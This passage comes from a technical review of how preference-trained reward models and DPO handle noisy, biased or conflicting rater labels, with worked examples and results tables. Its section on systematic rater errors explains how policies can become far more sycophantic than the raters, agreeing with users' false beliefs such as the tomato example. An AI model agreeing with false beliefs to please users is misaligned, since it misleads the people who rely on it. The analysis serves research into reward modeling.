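The correction could also make memorization worse. Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, the corrected loss is the same as

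C(m) = L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

The extra term pushes every margin up at a constant rate, whether the label is right or wrong. At a flip rate of 0.3, that push is 0.75, more than the ordinary loss exerts at a margin of 0. A network that fits each label separately can lower this loss without limit, and its margins grow much faster than with ordinary training. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proof by limiting the size of the parameters. In practice, the correction relies on the network pooling similar pairs, just as ordinary training does.

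In their main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to complete film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and 40% of the 10,000 training pairs were labeled wrongly. After 1,000 steps, the average true reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. Applying the same correction to a separate reward model raised the policy's average reward from 0.78 to 0.94. The researchers had removed near ties from this dataset, which probably made the errors easier to average out.

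The advantage was smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the true flip rate is unknown. Of the four values tried, 0.1 gave the best accuracy. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

### Losses that need no flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need to know ε by using symmetric losses. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K at every margin. Its average over right and wrong labels is then

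(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K, then flipping labels at random with a fixed probability below 1/2 multiplies the expected loss by a positive number and adds a constant. Neither changes which reward function has the lowest average loss. The sigmoid loss ℓ(m) = σ(−m) is symmetric with K = 1, but the Bradley–Terry loss is not symmetric.

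If a model ranks a pair 5 points against its label, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss has magnitude 0.99, so training pushes hard to fit the label. The slope of the sigmoid loss has magnitude only 0.007, so the pair has almost no effect. This is useful if the label is a mistake. But if the model has already learned a strong length rule, a correct label in favor of a short, honest answer also has little effect under the sigmoid loss.

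Symmetric losses preserve the order of the rewards but not their size. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry margin grows with the share of raters who prefer a response, but the sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite margin whether 55% or 90% of them do. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough for the optimal policy to earn a higher true reward than the starting policy. This guarantee is weak because the improvement may be small, and the result that noisy labels lead to a correct ranking assumes unlimited data on every possible pair.

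They compared the losses on the digit pairs and on two language datasets, where they trained Llama-3.2 3B for one epoch on 20,000 pairs. The digit rows below give accuracy. The other rows give the percentage of responses that GPT-4o mini judged more helpful than a reference response.

| Task and loss | 0% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: Bradley–Terry | 89.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
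| Digits: sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness: DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness: robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness: sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback: DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback: robust DPO | 60.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback: sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

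The sigmoid loss helped most on the digits, where long training had let the network fit the wrong labels. On UltraFeedback, it was 3 points ahead of DPO with no labels flipped and 5.2 points ahead with 40% flipped. Part of its advantage may therefore have nothing to do with label errors, unless the original labels already contained many.

Robust DPO did no better than DPO here, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. This contradicts the film-review result, but the comparison may not be sound. In their appendix, the robust DPO loss adds εL(−m) instead of subtracting it. If their code had the same error, they were testing a rescaled form of label smoothing. The appendix also swaps the weights for label smoothing. In code, that would have reversed the preferences, so both errors may be only in the text.

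### Guessing the flip rate wrongly

With real data, a developer has to guess the flip rate. If the guess is e, the corrected loss treats an observed share q as a true preference of (q − e)/(1 − 2e). For the pair with a true preference of 0.9 and a true flip rate of 0.3, q is 0.66, and the guess has these effects:

| Assumed flip rate | Inferred preference | Best-fitting margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
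| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.33 | 0.97 | 3.50 |
| 0.34 or more | 1 | infinite |

If the guessed flip rate is too low, the estimated margin is still too small, but it is closer to the truth than with no correction. A guess only slightly too high can make the margin infinite. For example, when no labels are wrong and q is 0.9, assuming a flip rate of 0.1 makes it infinite. The ranking stays the same in all these cases, provided there are enough similar pairs to estimate q. When the flip rate is uncertain, it seems safer to guess low.

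*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also found in simulations that methods that assume a positive flip rate do worse when that assumption is wrong. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to labels it rates as unreliable, had a relative error of 0.285 at 20% flips and 0.612 at 40%. A competing method that uses an assumed flip rate did only slightly worse, at 0.289 and 0.634.

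The robust DPO correction also assumes that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label. It may still help when errors depend on the pair, since robust DPO lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary DPO in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025). But *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested Dr. DPO, another method for noisy labels, on labels flipped according to response length, and it did worse than ordinary DPO once the flip rate reached 20%.

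## Systematic errors and disagreement among raters

Random errors cancel out over many similar pairs, but systematic errors don't. If raters tend to pick the answer that agrees with the user, even when the user is wrong, a network that pools similar pairs will learn to reward agreement. The better it generalizes, the more consistently it will reward agreement on new pairs. A lookup table would confine the mistake to the pairs it had stored.

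### When most raters make the same mistake

Suppose a user is convinced that the Romans cooked with tomatoes, and one response corrects the user while the other agrees. Suppose also that raters are told to favor honesty but pick the agreeable false answer in 60% of such comparisons. The table shows the probability that most labels in a group of similar pairs favor the false answer, next to the earlier figures for random errors that flip 40% of labels.

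| Similar pairs | 40% random flips | 60% preference for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

More data corrects the random errors but makes the wrong rule look more certain. The best-fitting margin is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 in favor of the false answer, with a standard error of 0.20 for 100 comparisons and 0.02 for 10,000. Held-out pairs don't reveal the problem if the same raters label them, because a rule that always rewards agreement matches 60% of their new choices, while the honesty rule matches 40%.

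The resulting policy can be far more agreeable than the raters. With β at 0.1, a margin of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 58, so a policy that agreed with the user's false belief 20% of the time would then agree 94% of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) find that under light optimization, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeable responses earn more reward on average than corrections. Under heavy optimization, a few agreeable responses with extremely high rewards can increase it even if corrections earn more on average.

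Raters can also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to stressful material may change what raters prefer. Suppose rested raters pick a soothing response over a more useful one 45% of the time, and strained raters pick it 90% of the time. If strained raters supply 30% of the labels, the soothing response wins 58.5% of all comparisons. This can happen without raters influencing one another, as long as the strain shifts their preferences in the same direction.

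Checking whether raters agree would make matters worse here. Two strained raters agree 82% of the time and two rested raters only about half the time, so the strained raters look more reliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing responses.

### What automatic noise estimates measure

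Estimates of how many preference labels are wrong vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that searches for label errors, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
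| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |

If 47.8% of SHP's labels really were random flips, the labels would contain almost no information, since the flips would shrink every preference to less than a twentieth of its true size. But Cleanlab flags a label when a model confidently predicts a different one, which does not show that the label is wrong. The model normally has not trained on the example in question, and its confidence in the other label must reach its average confidence in that label on examples that have it.

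This method cannot distinguish errors from honest disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer one style of answer and 40% prefer another, even a perfect model can only assign the majority choice a probability of 0.6. If every pair is like this, every minority label looks like an error, although no rater made one. In the tomato example, the program would flag the 40% of labels that are right and pass the 60% that are wrong.

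The form of the data may also have raised the estimate for HH-RLHF. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) counts 160,800 pairs in this dataset, exactly half the number of samples in the table. This suggests that Pan and colleagues tested each response separately for whether its label should be "preferred" or "rejected". But "rejected" only means worse than the other response in the pair. A response better than 80% of the others still loses a fifth of its comparisons, and a model given only that response would treat each loss as a label error. If responses are paired at random and the better one is always preferred, a quarter of the labels contradict the best guess from one response alone. Cleanlab's cutoffs would flag some of these correct labels, though not all.

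The three datasets with low estimates avoid this problem because they score each response on its own. But inaccurate labels can also produce low estimates. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback scores, and a single judge with a consistent bias gives labels that are easy to predict.

Whether a minority label counts as an error depends on whether the question has one right answer for everyone. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labels as imperfect measurements and proposes a method for assessing whether a single truth or a separate truth for each rater fits a task better.

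### Ten reward models and a vote

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, made an earlier attempt to find wrong labels using reward models. They trained ten on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and defined the strength of a preference as the average of the ten reward margins. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, which means that the models, on average, ranked these pairs against their labels even after training on them. In one near tie, with a strength of 0.0027, the user asked for a running routine and both responses were clarifying questions.

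They then sorted the pairs by strength and trained new reward models on one tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on pairs from the weakest fifth did worse than chance on validation data, and those trained on pairs from the next fifth scored about 50%. Flipping the labels in the weakest fifth made models trained on those pairs more accurate. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 weakest validation pairs, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero and 95.6% of the 500 strongest.

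Revel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a reward model with 435 million parameters. After training on HH-RLHF, it still ranked 26% of the pairs against their labels. A version of GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after this training, but on only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. They conclude that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'.

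Many of the disputed labels may well be wrong, but agreement between models is limited evidence of this, because models can share a bias. Ten models trained on the tomato comparisons would all rank the false answer higher, and flipping the labels that conflict with those rankings would raise the share of wrong labels from 60% to 100%. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to clean their validation data, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4.

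The vote also depends on the network not having memorized every label. If it had, every training pair would have a positive margin, and the quarter of pairs that look suspicious would no longer stand out.

Agreement between people is just as ambiguous. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If every question had one right answer and both groups made independent errors at the same rate, the error rate would be about 24.5%. But the two groups could also agree only 63% of the time without making any errors, if people want different things.

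### One reward function for several groups

A standard reward model gives each response a single score, even when raters want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input hidden context. It can be the rater's income, mood or instructions. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

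B(a) = average over the other responses b of P(a preferred to b)

(Their definition differs slightly, but the ranking is the same.) The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward function can take any form.

Suppose someone asks whether a business plan is sound, and raters rank three critical responses: a blunt one, a gentle one and a vague one. From best to worst, 60% of the raters rank them blunt, gentle, vague, and the other 40% rank them gentle, vague, blunt.

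| Response | Wins against blunt | Wins against gentle | Wins against vague | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

The blunt response beats each of the others with 60% of the votes, yet the gentle one gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda counting. Without the vague response, the blunt one would get the highest reward. The reward model's ranking of two good responses can therefore depend on which bad responses the dataset contains.

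Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% group falsely claimed to prefer the vague response to the gentle one, the gentle response's count would fall to 0.40 and the blunt one would come first. The errors in these labels would be systematic and deliberate.

Comparisons also omit how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from the information and the other 20%, who are low-income, each gain 20, including it brings an average gain of 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out. The comparisons would be identical if the low-income students gained only 1 point, even though leaving the information out would then be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues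 prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Hidden context does little harm when it adds independent, identically distributed noise to each response's value, because the learned ranking then normally matches the ranking by average value. This result applies less directly to a finite dataset with one label per pair, because a network that memorizes a label stores the view of the one rater who judged that pair.

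HH-RLHF has a known source of hidden context, since raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They measured how often each model preferred a harmful response when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Training labels and method | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
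|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional method predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters applied different standards. The cautious score uses the 1st percentile of the range, which penalizes responses that some raters would strongly reject. This penalty reflects a decision about whose objections matter and does not correct errors. The mixture of standards is another reason to doubt the 39% noise estimate for this dataset, since a model that has learned mainly to judge helpfulness can misclassify a correct harmlessness label as an error.

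### Error rates that differ from pair to pair

Some methods try to estimate which labels are likely to be wrong. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, each pair has its own flip probability ε, which a small model predicts from features such as the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is and the current reward margin. If p is the policy's implied probability that the labeled choice is truly better, the loss is

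−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

Suppose the current margin is 2 points against the label, so p is 0.12. Training pushes toward the label with a strength of 0.88 if ε is 0, but only 0.12 if ε is 0.3. The push is zero when ε is 0.5, and when ε is 0.9, training pushes away from the label with a strength of 0.10.

With the correct flip probabilities and enough data, this loss leads to the same policy as clean labels would, but those probabilities are hard to find. If the agreeable false answer wins 60% of comparisons, raters may truly prefer it 60% of the time and make no errors, or they may truly prefer it 10% of the time and have a flip rate of 62.5%. Both cases would produce the same labels. The paper's proof that the estimated flip probabilities converge assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

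In the experiments, the researchers flipped labels according to features of the pairs and measured accuracy on unflipped UltraFeedback pairs. The results for a 1-billion-parameter model were:

| Accuracy (%) | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| Robust DPO (one flip rate for all pairs) | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Separate flip rate for each pair | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

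The advantage is large, but these errors were unusually easy to predict. A formula used each pair's features to calculate a flip probability, and the researchers flipped the label of every pair above 0.8, so the features fully determined which labels were wrong. With the original labels, the method did no better than DPO. Its responses beat the starting model's in 66.9% of comparisons, and DPO's did so in 67.0%.

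Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, looks for labels that conflict with those of similar texts. It matches training examples with the model's predictions and penalizes a match if the texts differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree. It leaves the examples with the highest penalties unmatched and excludes them from training. Cleanlab's noise estimate sets the share to exclude, so an error in that estimate can make the method exclude too many or too few examples.

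With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM explained 30.8% of the variation in HelpSteer scores, compared with 8.7% for ordinary training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 77.2% and 64.2%. The method allows the error rate to vary by pair, but the flip rates in these tests depended at most on whether the label was positive or negative. It also assumes that similar texts should get similar rewards and that correct labels fit this pattern better than wrong ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors look like a genuine pattern. In the tomato example, the honest labels would conflict with their neighbors, so the method would tend to drop them.

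More reliable labels for a random sample can reveal a shared bias. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) allows the ordinary labels to have any kind of error, including errors that all raters share. But the sample must be random with known sampling probabilities, and the more reliable labels must be correct by the standard the developer wants to apply. If experts checked 500 of 10,000 tomato comparisons, they would find about 300 wrong labels and could estimate the error rate to within about 4 percentage points.

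### A limit on what raters can convey

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that some error would remain no matter how many labels developers collected. In this account, a rater compresses values U into a judgment H, then expresses the judgment as feedback Y. Each step can lose information about U but cannot add any, so Y contains at most C bits about U, where C is the capacity of the narrower step, averaged over contexts.

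Suppose there are M possible sets of values, all equally likely, and acting on the wrong set costs at least d. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how well anyone can identify the right one from C bits. It gives

average loss ≥ d · (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. With 1,024 sets of values, log₂ M is 10. If the feedback is a single comparison, C is at most 1 and the loss is at least 0.8d. With 4 bits, the loss is at least 0.5d. The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot cross the bound.

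That conclusion does not hold for ordinary preference data. Cao's proof gives the learner a single piece of feedback about the values in question. When many comparisons reflect the same values, each can add information, and n independent comparisons can convey up to n times as much as one. The bound then changes as follows:

| Comparisons | Bound with no errors (1 bit each) | Bound with 30% random flips (0.12 bits each) |
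|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80d | 0.89d |
| 5 | 0.40d | 0.84d |
| 10 | 0 | 0.78d |
| 40 | 0 | 0.43d |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

Ten error-free comparisons can identify one of 1,024 sets of values if each comparison rules out half of those that remain. Randomly flipped answers increase the number of comparisons needed but do not permanently limit what can be learned. Elsewhere in the paper, Cao lets the total information grow with the number of samples but draws a new target for each sample, so evidence about any one target never accumulates.

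Two other assumptions affect the size of the bound. A pretrained model may already favor some sets of values over others, which reduces how much the labels have to convey. The value of d can also be small. If the target is a ranking of ten responses and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order, Cao's construction sets d at 1/45, so the bound cannot exceed about 2%.

Collecting more labels cannot remove all the error when every label lacks the same information. Suppose the 1,024 sets of values form 16 groups of 64, and raters with any of the values in a group would make the same choices equally often. Then no number of comparisons can convey more than 4 bits. Cao's bound puts the loss at 0.5d or more, but the true minimum is 0.98d, because the learner can only guess among the 64 sets in a group. The same problem arises in the grant example, where the comparisons are identical whether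 the poorer students gain 1 point or 20. Distinguishing these cases would take a different kind of question, such as asking users how much the information would help them.

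## How gradient descent chooses among functions that fit the same preferences

Even if every label were right and all raters agreed, many reward functions would fit the same comparisons. Which one a network learns depends on the implicit bias of its training, a tendency, which nobody specified, to reach some of these functions rather than others. This bias comes from the order in which gradient descent learns patterns, the solution it approaches after long training, and the features the network already has from pretraining.

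### Common patterns come first

Networks learn some real examples more easily than others, whereas a lookup table stores every example with equal ease. Arpit and colleagues trained a small network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starts. The network got many real images right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, the network's success rate varied little between examples, about as much as chance alone would produce. This suggests that some real images are easy because they share patterns with others.

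They also replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as it began to fit the random ones. Meanwhile, the network's decision boundaries became more intricate, and a tiny change in the pixels could change the prediction for far more images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels but had little effect on real data. These results are experimental and cover only two image datasets.

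A linear reward shows why common patterns have a head start. Suppose a reward model scores responses by a weighted sum of three features, and describe each training pair by how far the preferred response exceeds the rejected one on each feature. In 99 ordinary pairs, the preferred response is 3 units longer and 1 unit better in quality, which gives (3, 1, 0). In one exception, the preferred response is shorter but still better, which gives (−3, 1, s). The third feature is a private mark, a detail such as an odd turn of phrase that occurs in no other pair, and s is its size. All weights start at zero, so every pair pushes equally hard on the first step, and the weights move in the direction

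99 × (3, 1, 0) + (−3, 1, s) = (294, 100, s)

The model gives length almost three times as much weight as quality. It ranks the exception wrongly whether s is 1 or 10, because the other 99 pairs together have more influence on the fit.

For some networks, there is a proof that early training ignores a minority of wrong labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, consider a network with one hidden layer, a squared loss, and inputs that fall into tight clusters. All inputs in a cluster should have the same label, but a share of up to ρ of them have a wrong one. If the labels of different classes are at least δ apart on a scale from −1 to 1, the theorem requires

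ρ ≤ δ/8

With two classes, labeled −1 and 1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in every cluster can be wrong. If the network has enough hidden units, a limited number of gradient descent steps will very probably train it to classify every input near a cluster's center correctly, including the training inputs with wrong labels. Inputs in the same cluster push the weights in nearly the same direction, so the network soon learns the cluster's majority label. To fit a wrong label, the network has to separate that input from its close neighbors, and Li and colleagues prove that this requires weights far from their starting values.

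In an experiment with handwritten digits, half of the 50,000 training images had random labels. A network with 4.8 million parameters fitted nearly all of these labels after 200 epochs. When training stopped early, the network instead gave almost every training image its true label.

The proof also holds if the minority labels are correct judgments about unusual cases. If short, honest answers lie in a cluster where longer answers usually win, a network trained with early stopping will predict that the longer answers win there, contradicting the correct minority labels as well as the mistaken ones.

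### The solution that long training approaches

Longer training can change the rule, and for a linear reward the end point is known. Write h(x, y) for the features of a response and w for the weights, so that the reward is w · h(x, y), the sum of each feature times its weight. The reward margin of pair i is then w · dᵢ, where dᵢ is the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected response. With fixed features, Bradley–Terry training is therefore logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that if some w ranks every pair correctly, gradient descent with a small enough step size gives, after t steps,

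w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows at most as fast as log log t

Here ŵ is the shortest vector w that satisfies w · dᵢ ≥ 1 for every pair. The weights grow without bound, but their direction converges to that of ŵ. Among weight vectors of equal length, this direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible, so ŵ is the maximum-margin solution.

The reason is the tail of the loss, where a pair with a large margin m pushes on the weights with a strength of about e^(−m). A pair with a margin of 5 pushes roughly 150 times as hard as one with a margin of 10, so eventually only the pairs with the smallest margins matter. The weights become a sum of positive multiples of those pairs' differences, which is exactly the form of the maximum-margin solution.

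The theorem holds for any starting point and needs no penalty on the weights. Apart from a restricted case, it doesn't cover networks whose features change during training. Convergence is also very slow. The distance from the final direction typically shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring t, for example from a thousand to a million. A reward model trained for one or two epochs may stop far from this limit.

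### When memorizing an exception is cheap

In the example, the 99 ordinary pairs are identical, so the maximum-margin solution has only two conditions to meet. If L, Q and M are the weights on length, quality and the private mark, these are

3L + Q ≥ 1 and −3L + Q + sM ≥ 1

The solution with the smallest sum of squares is

L = 3s²/(36 + 10s²), Q = (36 + s²)/(36 + 10s²), M = 18s/(36 + 10s²)

The last column of the table gives the margin on a new pair in which the better response is shorter and there is no private mark.

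| Size of the mark, s | Weight on length | Weight on quality | Weight on the mark | Margin on a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.17 | −0.74 |

Every row fits all the training pairs with a margin of exactly 1. At s = 1, the mark is too faint to offset a large weight on length, so the network has to rely mostly on quality. Long training then replaces the length rule of the first step with a quality rule, so stopping early would have been a mistake. At s = 10, a small weight on the mark adds 1.74 to the exception's margin, more than the 0.87 that length takes away, so the network memorizes the exception and keeps the length rule for everything else. The switch between these two outcomes comes at s ≈ 2.1.

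The weights (0, 1, 0), which count quality alone, would also satisfy both conditions. But their sum of squares is 1, compared with 0.13 for the solution at s = 10, so the shortcut with a stored exception is the smaller solution by this measure.

More exceptions help if each has its own mark. With K exceptions, the weights on length and quality are the same as for a single exception with a mark of size s/√K, because the network needs K separate weights to fit the marks. At s = 10, the model needs 23 exceptions to rank new ones correctly. Repeating the same exception 23 times would not change the limit, because copies add no new conditions.

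Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in image classifiers in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. One task was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. Another was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matches the bird's habitat. The researchers gave rare groups extra weight in the loss so that each group counted equally, and measured the error rate in the group with the most errors relative to its size.

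On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the training images and 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group test errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On the bird photographs, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while no model that fitted all the training images got below 42.4%. The small models could not memorize the rare images, so the extra weight on those images pushed them toward features that worked for every group. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn whichever solution requires memorizing fewer examples.

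Their simulations support this. Larger models did worse on the rare groups only when those groups were small enough and the shortcut was informative enough. With groups of equal size, the largest models did best. The linear example gives the same result if ordinary pairs have private marks too. When there are as many exceptions as ordinary pairs, relying on length doesn't reduce the memorization needed, and the weight on length is zero. Discarding examples from the common groups worked much better than giving more weight to examples from the rare groups. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it, both on average and in the worst group.

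The solution also depends on the optimizer. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, approaches the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values instead of squares. In the example, this solution uses only quality if s is below 3 and ignores quality if s is above 3. At s = 2.5, coordinate descent would rank a new exception correctly and gradient descent would not.

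Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, also changes the bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with gradient descent on small two-layer networks and clustered artificial data. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the best possible boundary. Adam also generalized better on several datasets with misleading shortcuts. Results for plain gradient descent may therefore overstate how strongly practical training favors shortcuts.

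In a real reward model, the features also change during training, so a private mark can grow. That could explain why the hidden states in Hong and colleagues' reward models moved apart so unevenly, though they did not test this. Their penalty on the average reward, which evened out the hidden states, may have led to shorter responses by making memorization harder and so weakening the length rule. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that stronger regularization reduced the worst-group error of large models but somewhat lowered their average accuracy.

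### A scoring head or the model's own probabilities

How a network computes its reward also affects which responses it treats as similar. An explicit reward model adds a scoring head, a single set of weights applied to the language model's hidden state for the whole response. An implicit reward model, as in DPO, computes the reward from the language model's probabilities. The two can start from the same model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, yet earlier studies found that implicit ones usually generalize worse. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the difference to the exact words in the responses.

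Suppose the hidden states stay fixed and only the last layer changes. One gradient step on a training pair with margin m then changes the explicit reward of a new response by

η σ(−m) × h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where η is the step size and the h's are hidden states. The reward rises if the new response's hidden state is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Hidden states encode much of a text's meaning, so a response can benefit without sharing any words with the training data.

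For the implicit model, suppose each response is a single token. The language model has a separate vector uᵥ for every token v, and the probability of v is proportional to exp(uᵥ · h), where h is the hidden state for the prompt. The normalizing constant cancels in the margin between two tokens, so the margin does not depend on any other token's vector. Training on "yes" against "no" therefore changes the vectors for only those two tokens. The vectors for "true" and "false" keep their initial values, so a test comparing those tokens still has a margin of zero.

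Razin and colleagues prove this for fixed hidden states and single-token responses. The implicit and explicit models can both fit the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% throughout training. Soudry and colleagues' result implies that the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the maximum-margin solution ranks correctly. Im and Li's guarantee for DPO with noisy labels is compatible with the 50% result because their new prompts have the same two answers as the training prompts.

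Implicit reward models can do worse than chance on longer responses. When training makes one wording more likely, it can make other wordings that would fit in the same place less likely. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models, without freezing the hidden states, to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of model had perfect accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models' accuracy stayed perfect, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

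They then trained both kinds on ordinary preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the UltraFeedback wording tests, they paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish.

| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
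| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scoring head's clear advantage when the wording changes does not extend to changes of subject. After training on chat, the implicit models did almost 10 points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why.

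They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models were right on 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit ones, but produced no correct routes, so a model can evidently learn to judge answers without learning to write them.

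A scoring head doesn't remove the length shortcut, because a hidden state can encode length as well as meaning. In the worked example, the head would still favor length at s = 10, no matter how well it handled paraphrases.

### Features and values from pretraining

The maximum-margin solution depends on how strongly the hidden states represent each feature. If pretraining had made differences in quality stand out more, the two kinds of pair might be (3, 2.6, 0) and (−3, 2.6, 10). The model would then need only one exception to rank new exceptions correctly, even though that exception would be as easy to memorize as before. A pretrained network that represents honesty clearly could learn an honesty rule from far fewer comparisons than a network that has to build that feature from scratch.

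Pretraining can also supply preferences that no rater expressed. Each step of gradient descent on a linear reward adds multiples of the feature differences between the responses in each training pair to the weights. If no pair differs on some feature, the weight on that feature keeps its value from pretraining throughout training. That weight can then determine which of two responses is preferred when they would otherwise score the same. This doesn't hold exactly for real networks because their features change during training, but something similar seems to happen.

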